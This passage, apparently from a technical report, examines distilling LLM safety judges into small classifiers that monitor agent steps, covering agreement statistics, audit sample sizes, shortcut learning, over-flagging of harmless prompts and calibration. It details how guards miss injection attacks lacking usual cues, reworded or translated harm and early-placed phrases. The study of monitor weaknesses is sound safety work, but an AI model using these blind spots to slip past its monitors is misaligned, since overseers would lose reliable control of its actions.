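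That explanation is only partly reassuring. If a judge and a person each flag five of 1,000 steps with no overlap, they agree on 99% of steps, but kappa is −0.005. The low kappa is fair, because they agreed on no violations. But if they had flagged one step in common, kappa would rise to about 0.2, so five positives are too few to tell how well they agree.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa to separate judges that are inconsistent from judges whose kappa is low because one label dominates. Raw agreement and kappa can also rank results in opposite orders. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a GPT-5-Nano judge agreed with human labels on 91.9% of one dataset and 93.0% of another, but kappa was 0.838 on the first and 0.766 on the second. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 50%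 on the first dataset and 70% on the second, so the judge beat chance by less on the second dataset despite its higher raw agreement.

The same student can get a different kappa on a different log. If hazards made up 10% of the steps instead of 0.1%, and the student kept its recall of 40% and its false-positive rate of 0.05%, agreement would fall to about 94% and kappa would rise to 0.54. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to kappa partly for this reason, and partly because it measures whether two raters are consistent, while a developer choosing a judge wants to know which rater is right. The second objection matters less for distillation, because the developer also needs to know how consistent the student is with the judge.

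The paper's preferred alternative is the average of the share of positives that a classifier catches and the share of negatives that it passes. This average does not depend on how common hazards are. With the judge's verdicts as the reference, the student scores 0.70, and a classifier that labels everything "safe" scores 0.50. But a student that caught 60% of the judge's positives and flagged 10% of everything else would score 0.75 while raising almost 100,000 false alarms. That student would be much worse for an agent that runs the classifier at every step.

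A developer who publishes the four counts doesn't have to choose one summary. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend something similar for social media platforms, which European law requires to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They interpret accuracy as precision and recall, and warn that a summary score alone can obscure whether a platform removes too much or too little. Publishing the four counts for each kind of hazard, and for permitted exceptions, lets readers check all three views.

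### How many steps a test needs

Judge verdicts are expensive, so a developer will usually test the student on a sample. A random sample of about 4,200 steps would be enough to measure agreement to within roughly 0.1 percentage points, but the judge would flag only about four of those steps, far too few to measure recall.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the general relation. If hazards make up a share $\epsilon$ of all steps and the true recall is $R$, then estimating recall to within $\pm w$ takes about

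$$n\approx\frac{z^{2}R(1-R)}{w^{2}\,\epsilon}$$

randomly drawn steps, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a recall of 40% to within five points takes about 369 positives. When the judge flags one step in 1,000, that means about 369,000 steps.

A developer may only want to know whether the student misses very few positives. If the student catches all $n$ of the judge's positives in a random sample, a true miss rate of 5% or more becomes implausible once $0.95^{n}$ drops below 0.05, which happens at $n=59$. If the student misses one, the developer needs 93 positives to reach the same conclusion.

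Finding 59 positives of any kind takes about 59,000 steps. Irreversible actions occur once in 20,000 steps, so finding 59 of them takes about 1.2 million steps, more than the whole log contains. The judge would need nearly eleven days to process that many at 792 milliseconds per step, the speed Liu and colleagues measured for a reasoning guard.

A developer who has already paid for a million verdicts to train the student could hold out 100,000 of them for testing. This test set would contain about 100 flagged steps, of which five would be irreversible. Even if the student caught all five, its true miss rate on irreversible actions could still be as high as 45%. A test of this size can therefore reveal little about how well the student catches rare hazards.

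A test set of mostly harmful examples, like the independent gold set of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, contains far more positives for the same effort. But its hazards may differ from those an agent encounters, and recall on one mix of hazards may not carry over to another.

### Sampling by the student's score

Stratified sampling makes better use of a limited number of judge calls. The developer divides the log into groups, judges a larger share of the groups that are likely to contain hazards, and scales each result up to the size of its group. If group $h$ has $N_h$ steps, $b_h$ is the share of its sampled steps that the judge flags, and $a_h$ is the share that both models flag, the estimate of recall is

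$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_h N_h\,a_h}{\sum_h N_h\,b_h}.$$

In simulations, Wei and colleagues found that grouping examples by a trained classifier's scores greatly reduces the work needed to estimate recall. The student already produces such scores, but the table shows how using them could go wrong. The division of the 600 misses between the last two groups is invented.

| Student's score | Steps in log | Judge would flag | Steps sent to judge |
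|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| 1% to 50% | 9,100 | 300 | 9,100 |
| Below 1% | 990,000 | 300 | 1,000 |

This plan needs 11,000 judge calls instead of a million, and it finds every miss in the middle group. The bottom group has one miss per 3,300 steps, so a sample of 1,000 will contain no misses about 74% of the time. The developer would then estimate recall at 400 out of 700, or 57%, when it is actually 40%. If the sample happens to include one miss, it counts as 990 misses, and the estimate drops to 24%. The estimated number of misses would be correct on average over many audits, but a single audit would usually overestimate the student's recall.

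Confident misses also matter most for the dispute about rare hazards. This kind of audit fails to catch them for the same reason that a cascade does, since a cascade sends the judge only the steps with intermediate scores. If all 45 irreversible actions that the classifier missed were in the bottom group, the developer would have to judge about 66,000 steps from that group for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

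Grouping by something other than the student's score can help. The developer could have the judge check every command that changes a backup setting, if there are only a few thousand of them, but someone has to suspect backup settings first. The developer could also group by scores from a second classifier trained on different data, provided that it doesn't overlook the same steps. Sending part of the budget to the bottom group is also worthwhile, even when the first sample from it contains no hazards.

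### Students that could match their teachers and don't

A student may disagree with its teacher because it is missing input or has too few parameters. Stanton and colleagues found a third cause by giving students the same design as their teachers, which made a perfect copy possible.

With small networks that recognise handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images, given enough training examples. With 56-layer networks on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training methods reached 86% agreement.

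These students did not match their teachers even on the examples they had trained on. Agreement on the training data was 95% with 50,000 synthetic images, and it fell to about 60% when the images were most heavily distorted. Longer training helped a little, raising agreement on the training data in a 20-layer network from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

To test whether the training process was the problem, Stanton and colleagues started some students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights still ended up far from the teacher, while those that started three-eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. A student could therefore match its teacher almost exactly, but ordinary training from a random start did not find the weights needed to do so.

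This makes low agreement weaker evidence that the student lacks capacity. A developer who sees many flips and switches to a larger student may be addressing the wrong problem. The figures do not transfer directly to safety classifiers. CIFAR-100 has 100 possible answers, which leaves much more room for disagreement than "safe" and "unsafe", and safety students usually start from a pretrained language model instead of random weights. However, Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity on film reviews, a text task with a simple verdict.

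The researchers also point out that high agreement needn't come from copying. If three models are trained independently and have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the first can agree with the third on at most 60% of inputs, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%. To separate copying from general accuracy, the researchers distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher. Such students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own student did. A developer could run the same control by training a second student on another judge's verdicts. If both students agree equally well with the first judge, most of the agreement probably comes from steps that any competent classifier gets right.

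It is less clear whether closer copying makes a student better. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a network into another of the same design, more data raised the student's agreement with its teacher but lowered its test accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, agreement and accuracy both rose.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) revise this account in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by varying the amount of training data. They trained pairs of identical students, one on a teacher's outputs and one on the original labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the students trained on the teacher's outputs were about 25 points more accurate than those trained on labels, but with the full dataset the difference was only about two points. The students that gained the most accuracy from distillation also had the largest increases in agreement with their teachers, relative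 to students trained on labels, although none reached 100% agreement. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with hard labels reduced the gains, especially when data were scarce. This could matter for judges that return only a word, but a teacher's probabilities for 100 classes contain much more information than one probability of "unsafe".

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found a much weaker link between agreement and performance in language models. They distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 14 tasks in mathematics and common sense. The rank correlations ran from −0.63 to 0.21, and the two clearly significant ones in mathematics were both negative. Student size may explain some of this. Larger students agreed less with their teachers after distillation but generally scored higher,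 so pooling the sizes could produce a negative correlation even if closer copying helped each student.

Lanzillotta and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because it holds the student's design fixed. It also resembles the situation of a developer who has a strong judge and a modest log of verdicts, and that developer probably does gain from closer agreement. But both studies concern average performance, so they don't show that a student that agrees more closely with the judge catches more of the rare hazards.

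### Equal scores and different answers

The clearest measurements of how an average hides individual changes come from research on compression, which Hooker and colleagues also studied, rather than distillation. They are better evidence of what matching average scores can hide than of how many verdicts distillation flips.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models' answers on seven benchmarks before and after storing the models' weights in fewer bits. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which can't happen with a yes-or-no verdict.

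The two kinds of flip nearly cancel, even though most answers start out right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between a model's best and second-best answers, since a small disturbance more easily overturns a narrow margin. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average margin on a broad knowledge test was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of that model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

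For a safety judge that is usually right, the flips would have to be more uneven to cancel out. If the judge is wrong on 10% of steps, the student must flip the judge's wrong verdicts at nine times the rate of the right ones to be equally accurate. A small difference in accuracy could mean that this has happened, or that the student flipped few verdicts of either kind.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for this pattern in public records of 1,707 evaluations, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, yet the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%, and only 17 of the 145 had no changes. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Across all 1,707 evaluations, the median share of changed items was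 about five times the median change in accuracy.

Most of these records come from volunteers who compressed models from 2023, and the rest come from one vendor, so they are not a random sample of compressed models. Many of the tests are also small, which makes an exact tie more likely. Even so, a single tie with many changed answers is enough to show that equal accuracy does not mean equal behaviour.

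Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and none had released the item-by-item answers for the tasks in question. His remedy is to declare a margin $m$ and then use enough items to test it. If the share of changed items is $p_d$ and the true difference in accuracy is zero, the test needs about

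$$n=\left(\frac{2.49}{m}\right)^{2}p_d$$

items for an 80% chance of success. At the typical $p_d$ of 12% and a margin of two points, this is about 1,855 items.

For rare hazards, the remedy works only if the developer applies the margin to recall on each kind of hazard, which again requires many more steps. In the million-step log, $p_d$ is 0.11%, so testing overall accuracy with a margin of 0.2 points takes only about 1,700 steps, of which the judge would flag about two. If the judge's verdicts are all correct, the classifier that always answers "safe" is only 0.1 points less accurate than the judge and also counts as equivalent.

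In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) removed 12 layers from Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses between named options, and trained the shortened model on the original's outputs. On the kind of question Laya was trained for, the shortened model disagreed with the original on 44% of decisions before distillation and 9% after. On public benchmark questions of an unfamiliar kind, disagreement fell only from 62% to 45%.

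A developer who tested only on familiar questions would have missed most of the remaining changes. The 45% probably overstates the practical loss, though, since Laya was close to guessing on the unfamiliar questions. Training the shortened model on the labels instead of Laya's outputs left 9.7% of decisions on familiar questions changed, compared with 8.6% for distillation. As in Stanton and colleagues' control, most of the agreement did not depend on learning from Laya. All the familiar questions were synthetic, with labels from language models.

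Khan and Tiwari also found that when they rounded Laya's weights, the average difference between the old and new probabilities was a good guide to how many decisions changed, but it was not when they deleted layers. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between average divergence and flips on one benchmark, but that was also for rounded weights. A student built to a different design departs from its judge in much more than the precision of its weights, so a developer should count its flips directly.

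Some flips come from the judge itself, though Khan and Tiwari found none when they reran the uncompressed model on 2,294 questions with different batch sizes and orderings. A judge that writes its answers with some randomness may be less stable. GPT-5-Nano, the judge in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, always runs with such randomness, so the researchers stored its labels and reused them. Running a judge twice on the same steps gives a baseline for the student. If the second run flags only 900 of the 1,000 steps that the first one flagged, a student with 90% recall matches the first run about as well as the judge's own second run does.

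### When judge and student are wrong together

A judge can also repeat the same wrong verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges that gave almost identical answers on repeated runs but strongly favoured responses because of their position in the prompt. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent. A student can likewise have high agreement with its judge by reproducing the judge's consistent mistakes.

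Treating the student's verdict as a second opinion is therefore misleading. Suppose the judge and the student are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 steps, and they share 80 of these errors. They agree on 960 steps and are both wrong on 80 of them, so learning that the student agrees lowers the chance that the judge is wrong only from 10% to 8.3%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 820 steps and both be wrong on only 10 of those, or 1.2%.

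Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters among judges that choose the better of two responses. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they calculate an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Ten judges based on five open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right on 91% to 93% of the same kind of comparison, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a smaller set of safety comparisons, the correlation was 0.60.

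The formula describes how much the judges' average error rate would vary, and Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. As a rough guide, though, the correlation of 0.78 in the example with 80 shared errors means that the judge and student together count as about 1.1 independent judges. A student may well share more errors with its judge than these models share with one another, because its training rewards it for reproducing the judge's errors.

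A panel of judges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If their errors had a correlation of 0.21, the seven judges whose majority vote trained Jeon and colleagues' encoders would be equivalent to about three independent judges. Using models from different companies is not enough to make errors independent, since in Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different companies had almost the same error correlation as models from one company. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was much lower, at 0.07 on the main set of comparisons. Even so, a majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate on that set than a mixed panel's (93.3% against 91.5%). The mixed panel was more accurate on the safety comparisons (71.3% against 68.0%).

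Gold labels can reveal errors that the whole panel shares, and they can raise or lower the student's score. Suppose all 1,000 of the judge's flags in the log are correct, but it misses 17% of hazards, as Anthropic's judge did on 52 real cases. The log then contains about 1,205 hazards. If the student also misses the other 205, its true recall is 33%, not 40%. If 100 of its 500 extra flags are on those hazards instead, its true recall is about 41%, and 100 of its apparent false alarms were correct.

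Gold labels for the 1,100 steps where judge and student disagree would show which model is right more often on those steps, but they would not uncover hazards that both models missed. To find those, a developer with a small labeling budget must also spend some of it on the 998,500 steps that both models call safe. If the student also missed all 205 hazards that the judge missed, about one in 4,900 of those steps would be a hazard. The labels for these steps would need to come from a source other than the judge.

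## Whether the student learned the hazard or the wording that went with it

A student can match its judge on almost every step of a log and still have learned a different rule. Suppose that nearly every forbidden step in the file agent's log is a delete command, and nearly every other step is a harmless edit. The rule "flag the word *delete*" would reproduce the judge's verdicts about as well as the developer's real rule about files outside the workspace. When a model learns the simpler rule instead, researchers call it shortcut learning. The word "delete" is a surface feature, meaning that it often appears in harmful steps in the training data but isn't what makes them harmful.

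| Step | Contains "delete" | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the photo archive | yes | yes |
| Saves an edit to a project file | no | no |
| Searches the user's notes for the word "delete" | yes | no |
| Copies an empty file over the photo archive | no | yes |

If the log contains only plain deletions and edits, the developer can't tell which rule the student learned. The search and the overwrite reveal the difference, because a student that relies on the word penalises the harmless search and allows the overwrite that destroys the archive. If one forbidden step in a hundred is an overwrite and the rest are deletions, that student still has a recall of 99%.

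*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers an intuitive explanation of why training favours the shortcut. It concerns models that learn to refuse harmful requests, but the argument carries over to classifiers. Training tends to find simple cues first, and once a cue has made the loss small, little pressure remains to learn anything harder. The cross-entropy loss shows why. If $z$ is the student's raw score and $q=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is its probability, then

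$$\frac{\partial H(c,q)}{\partial z}=q-c .$$

When the student gives a forbidden deletion a probability of 50%, the example pushes the score up with a strength of 0.5. Once the word alone raises the probability to 99%, the push falls to 0.01, so the student learns fifty times more slowly from the rest of the example.

Judges can rely on shortcuts too. For example, frontier models sometimes misapply an exception because one phrase resembles its condition. The loss from distillation is therefore only the difference in accuracy between the judge and the classifier on inputs that contain either the hazard or its usual wording, but not both.

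### What a cue predicts and what a guard uses

A single cue can be enough to score well on existing test data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined 1,220 labelled steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads. They built a lookup table that gives each tool its most common label and ignores everything else about the step. When the table covered all four of the benchmark's domains, it reached an F1 of 0.901. When they left one domain out of the table and tested on that domain, F1 fell to 0.495, largely because only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain. A student that had learned only tool names would therefore score well on an ordinary test set and fail in a new setting.

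That doesn't show that real guards rely on tool names. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's own results show how misleading a correlation can be. In this data, a marker surrounds the text that attackers planted. Claude Haiku 4.5, which they used as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the marker in their history and 0.4% of those without it. They then reworded the marker in 64 steps, half of them safe, and changed nothing else. Haiku's block rate on the safe steps fell by only 17 percentage points. Most of the original gap presumably came from other differences between the steps, although the new marker also described the text as untrusted, so Haiku may have responded to the same warning in different words.

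Replacing tool names with meaningless codes raised Haiku's rate of blocking safe steps by 23 points, though it still blocked every unsafe step under both edits. GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts hardly changed on average, and a compressed copy of TS-Guard, a guard model for agent steps, changed 3 of 64 verdicts when the marker was reworded. The same cue can evidently matter a lot to one model and little to another, so a developer has to test the judge and the student separately.

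### Harmless text that looks harmful

Several benchmarks test for false alarms caused by alarming words. XSTest, as *CourtGuard* (2026) describes it, pairs safe prompts that contain sensitive words, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe prompts. PHTest contains harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran guards of several sizes on both. In the table, "area" is again the area under the precision-recall curve.

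| Guard | Parameters | False alarms on PHTest | Area on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 31.9% | 0.953 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 23.8% | 0.980 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 19.8% | 0.987 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 billion | 72.1% | 0.863 |
| Granite Guardian | 5 billion | 26.7% | 0.941 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 2.5% | 0.826 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 10.2% | 0.910 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 2.0% | 0.825 |

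In the Qwen3Guard family, the smallest model's false-alarm rate is 12 points higher than the largest's. But the largest still flags a fifth of these harmless prompts, which is about three-fifths of the smallest model's rate. The gap between the two Granite models is much wider, but they come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. ShieldGemma shows no trend with size. Its 2-billion-parameter version raises few false alarms because it flags little of anything, with an F1 of 0.17 on ToxicChat. These comparisons between models of different sizes only suggest what might happen when a developer distills one into another.

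OR-Bench is a set of 80,000 prompts meant to sound harmful without being harmful. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports results for a difficult subset of about 1,000 prompts. The largest model, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, did worst, flagging 90.5% of them. Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters flagged between 72.7% and 82.2%. Two distilled guards from the researchers' own company, neither larger than 4 billion parameters, flagged 7.2% and 14.9%. The company has an interest in these results, but they at least suggest that a student can be small without reacting to alarming words.

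However, a low score on this subset may not be a good sign. *DDOR* (2026) compared OR-Bench's labels with human ones on 300 prompts, 150 from the difficult subset and 150 from a set of toxic prompts. The published error rates imply that the annotators considered 56 of the 150 supposedly harmless prompts harmful. If that share of 37% holds for the whole subset, a guard that flags only 7.2% of it must miss at least four-fifths of the harmful prompts. But guards can also over-flag. Qwen3Guard's smallest model flagged 75% of the prompts that the annotators considered harmless.

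A classifier that supplies a training cost can also raise false alarms of this kind. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) studied the cost model from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains a chatbot with a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. They found that the cost model penalised sensitive terms regardless of context. When a user writing a novel asked how a character could pick a lock, the response advised calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this response 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

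The errors were common. Among 1,000 responses from a chatbot trained with this cost model, people confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the cost model passed only 86 safe ones. On two sets of responses to XSTest prompts, the cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32, while human reviewers scored 0.89 and 0.92.

Keywords may explain only part of this. A cost model that flags nearly everything could have its threshold in the wrong place, and Pandit and colleagues identify a second fault that would have that effect. The model learned partly from pairs of responses, and training pushed it to give one response in each pair a higher cost even when both were safe. Pandit and colleagues were also promoting a rival cost model. The model they criticized learned from human preferences rather than from a judge, so its errors can't be counted as a loss from distillation.

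### Harm without the usual signs

A classifier that relies on cues will also miss harm that lacks them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that defences trained to protect agents from attacks missed 73–86% of those that avoided the usual cues, and raised false alarms on 25–71% of benign content. A badly placed threshold would normally raise one error rate and lower the other. High rates of both suggest that the defences ranked the inputs badly, as they would if they had learned the cues instead of the threat.

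Guard models have similar faults. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that verdicts on responses depended partly on whether the response contained refusal language, and that this dependence was generally stronger in the smaller guard of each of three families. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that verdicts on requests depended on how plainly the harm was stated, even for a policy-reading judge with 120 billion parameters. A student distilled from that judge could therefore inherit much of the second fault, apart from any effect of its own smaller size.

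Translation changes the wording of a request but not what the user wants. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) used translated requests to test guards that judge an agent's steps. Every statistically significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In guards with 12 billion or more, all the significant changes were extra false alarms. Some smaller guards also raised more false alarms, so this is only a tendency, but it suggests that a small guard is more likely to miss a hazard when the wording is unfamiliar. If the agent manages files, a missed hazard could result in a lost archive, whereas a false alarm would waste some work.

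The position of a cue can matter as well as its presence. Lek and colleagues placed the decisive phrase at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The F1 of several guards fell sharply when the phrase came early in a long prompt. Moving the phrase could reverse the verdict in variants of a request for credit card details.

The file agent's student could therefore have the whole history and still give too little weight to permission the user gave twenty steps earlier. Lek and colleagues attribute the problem to models that read from left to right. An encoder shouldn't have this particular weakness, but a large judge that reads this way could share it. Their test didn't compare any student with its judge.

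### Hazards that were not in the training data

A hazard with no examples in the training data is the hardest test of what the student learned. The student has to recognise it from what it shares with familiar hazards, whereas the judge can apply the written rule.

A developer can measure the difference by training two students on the same log, with every example of one hazard removed for the second student, and testing both students and the judge on that hazard. Suppose the hazard is overwrites, and on new overwrites the judge has a recall of 80%, the student that saw overwrites in training 75%, and the student that didn't 40%. Distillation then lowered recall by 5 points even with overwrites in the training data, and removing them lowered it by another 35. Removing a whole source of data, such as one domain of tasks, tests whether the student relies on cues specific to that source, as it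 did for the table of tool names.

Results on unfamiliar inputs are mixed. *UniGuard*'s smallest model did almost as well as its larger ones on kinds of input missing from the training data, while Khan and Tiwari's shortened encoder differed from the original on 45% of unfamiliar questions. In a comparison closer to live use, Prem tested its 0.6-billion-parameter guard, *MiniGuard-v0.1*, against NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Guard, although all the figures are Prem's own.

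| Test | MiniGuard's score relative to the larger guard |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 99.5% |
| Production traffic | 91.1% |

Prem describes the first figure as accuracy, but both are ratios of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. On the benchmark, MiniGuard scored 0.893 and the larger guard 0.897. MiniGuard's score was about 0.4% lower than the larger guard's on the benchmark and 8.9% lower on production traffic, a gap roughly twenty times as large. Comparing the two guards on the same traffic already accounts for any difficulty they both had with it.

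The benchmark comes from the same dataset as most of MiniGuard's training examples, so the student could do well there by learning cues peculiar to that dataset. MiniGuard learned from the dataset's labels and from reasoning written by gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, not from Nemotron-Guard, the larger guard it is compared with. The 8.9% gap is therefore between a small guard and a larger one that did not train it, and a student trained on Nemotron-Guard's own verdicts might do better or worse.

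Prem suspected that small guards misread words such as "kill", "shoot" and "destroy", which occur in both threats and video game chat. The company had a 36-billion-parameter model write about 1,200 examples, covering both these words and subtle harm expressed without them. Adding these examples raised MiniGuard's relative score on production traffic by 1.6 points. Averaging the weights of three checkpoints from one training run then added 5.1 points but slightly lowered the benchmark score, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have rejected it.

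The production figure is probably optimistic for novel hazards. Prem chose what the new examples should cover after studying failures on production data, so the training partly prepared MiniGuard for the traffic Prem then tested it on. We also can't tell from the average whether the remaining errors were missed hazards or false alarms.

### Contrast pairs

The most direct test of what a student learned is a pair of inputs that share a cue but have different correct verdicts. For the file agent, one pair could be the same deletion command with and without the user's request for it. A classifier that uses only the command gets 50% accuracy on such inputs, but it scores zero if the developer counts a pair as correct only when both verdicts are correct.

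Other pairs can change the wording while the correct verdict stays the same. Deleting the photo archive and copying an empty file over it are both forbidden, so a student that flags only the deletion has probably learned the word "delete" rather than the hazard. The developer should run the judge on the same pairs and count a pair as a distillation loss only if the judge gets it right and the student gets it wrong.

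Existing datasets contain some usable pairs. In steps from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 actions that appear in both safe and unsafe contexts with the same tool and arguments. TS-Guard's average risk score was 0.92 in the unsafe contexts and 0.41 in the safe ones. The average was higher in the unsafe contexts for 11 of the actions and equal for the other five. TS-Guard must have used more than the action, but the comparison doesn't show that it understood who had authorised what.

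Lek and colleagues used paired examples to show that some guards let the prompt affect how they classify the response. They attached each of 250 safe responses once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one, and asked the guards to classify only the response. The share of responses labelled unsafe was higher with the unsafe prompts, by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It barely changed for two guards with a separate template for responses, so stating more clearly what to judge may fix this fault without a larger model.

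A pair is informative only if the edit changes what the developer meant to change. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had no independent check that their reworded steps kept the same meaning. But they ran each version three times and included a control that changed only the spacing, which moved Haiku's blocking rate on safe steps by about 3 points. A developer whose judge's output is somewhat random needs similar controls.

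Contrast pairs need far fewer judge calls than a search for rare hazards in the log. If the student gets all 59 of 59 randomly chosen pairs right, a failure rate of 5% or more is implausible, by the same calculation as for recall, and the test takes only 118 verdicts. The test doesn't cover cues that the pairs don't vary. To find such cues, the developer can fit classifiers that each use a single feature, such as the tool name or the command's length, to the judge's verdicts in the log. If one predicts the verdicts well, the student could have learned the same cue, and the developer can write pairs that separate that cue from the hazard.

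## Whether the student's scores can still be read as probabilities

Suppose the student gives a forbidden deletion a 60% chance of being a violation and the permitted version of the same command 40%. It passes that contrast pair because it ranks the two correctly and a threshold of 0.5 separates them. But it misstates the risk of both, and if the developer uses the raw score as the penalty, the permitted deletion is penalized two-thirds as much as the forbidden one.

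A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the steps it scores at 10% are hazardous. A classifier can rank examples well without being calibrated. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compared several guards on WildGuardMix. Qwen3Guard scored a random harmful example above a random harmless one 95.0% of the time, and a simple linear classifier adapted with labelled data did so 94.6% of the time. But Qwen3Guard's calibration error was twice as large, at 8.5% compared with 4.2%.

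### Two measures

That figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a developer sorts the steps into bands by score and finds the gap in each band between the average score $\bar q_b$ and the share of steps that are hazardous, $r_b$. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of steps $n_b$ in each band:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar q_b-r_b\big| .$$

Here is an invented log of 10,000 steps from the file agent, with gold labels.

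| Score band | Steps | Average score | Hazardous steps | Share hazardous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1% | 45 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Middle | 800 | 30% | 80 | 10% | 20 points |
| High | 200 | 90% | 120 | 60% | 30 points |

The ECE is only $0.90\times0.005+0.08\times0.20+0.02\times0.30=0.0265$, or 2.65%, and the bands are in the right order. But the scores add up to 510 expected violations, more than twice the 245 in the log.

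The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score $q_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a hazardous step and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i}(q_i-y_i)^2 .$$

If every step has its band's average score, the student's Brier score is 0.0215. Replacing each score with its band's true hazard rate would lower it to 0.0165. A classifier that gave all 10,000 steps a score of 2.45%, the overall hazard rate, would have an ECE of zero but couldn't tell any step from another. Its Brier score would be 0.0239, worse than the student's.

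Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) found something close to this in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, when they tried to correct the confidence that language models attach to their ratings of texts. Two standard methods often cut ECE from above 40% to below 3%, but largely by moving every confidence score towards the average accuracy. A developer should therefore look at both measures.

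Many studies of guard models compute ECE from the guard's confidence in its verdict. Steps scored at 1% and 99% then fall in the same band, because the guard is 99% confident in both verdicts. The version in the table is more informative for a score that serves as a cost.

### How the labels shape the scores

With a hard label, the loss on a single step keeps falling until the student's score reaches 0 or 1. A student with enough parameters to memorise its training steps therefore moves its scores towards these extremes, even on borderline cases. A loss that mixes hard and soft labels also pushes scores towards 0 or 1. With equal weights, it turns a judge's 60% into 80% and a judge's 40% into 20%, so two steps of similar risk get scores that differ by a factor of four.

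Hard labels distort the student's scores less when the student can't memorise them. As with missing input, its best score for steps it can't tell apart is then the share of them that the judge flags. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found this kind of calibration in language models, where students trained only on the teacher's top choice were calibrated to that choice and students trained on the teacher's full distribution were not. But such a score is the chance that the judge flags the step, not the chance that the step is forbidden. If the judge flags 700 of 1,000 similar deletions and only 600 are forbidden, the score will be 70% when the chance that a deletion is forbidden is 60%, and a test against the judge's verdicts would not show the error.

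Soft labels pass on the judge's overconfidence along with its uncertainty. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured this on multiple-choice algebra problems. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but only 44.7% of its answers were right. A student trained on its probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the answer from the teacher's internal states, and the classifier's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. A student that learned from this classifier had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. A developer with access to the judge's internal states could try the same approach.

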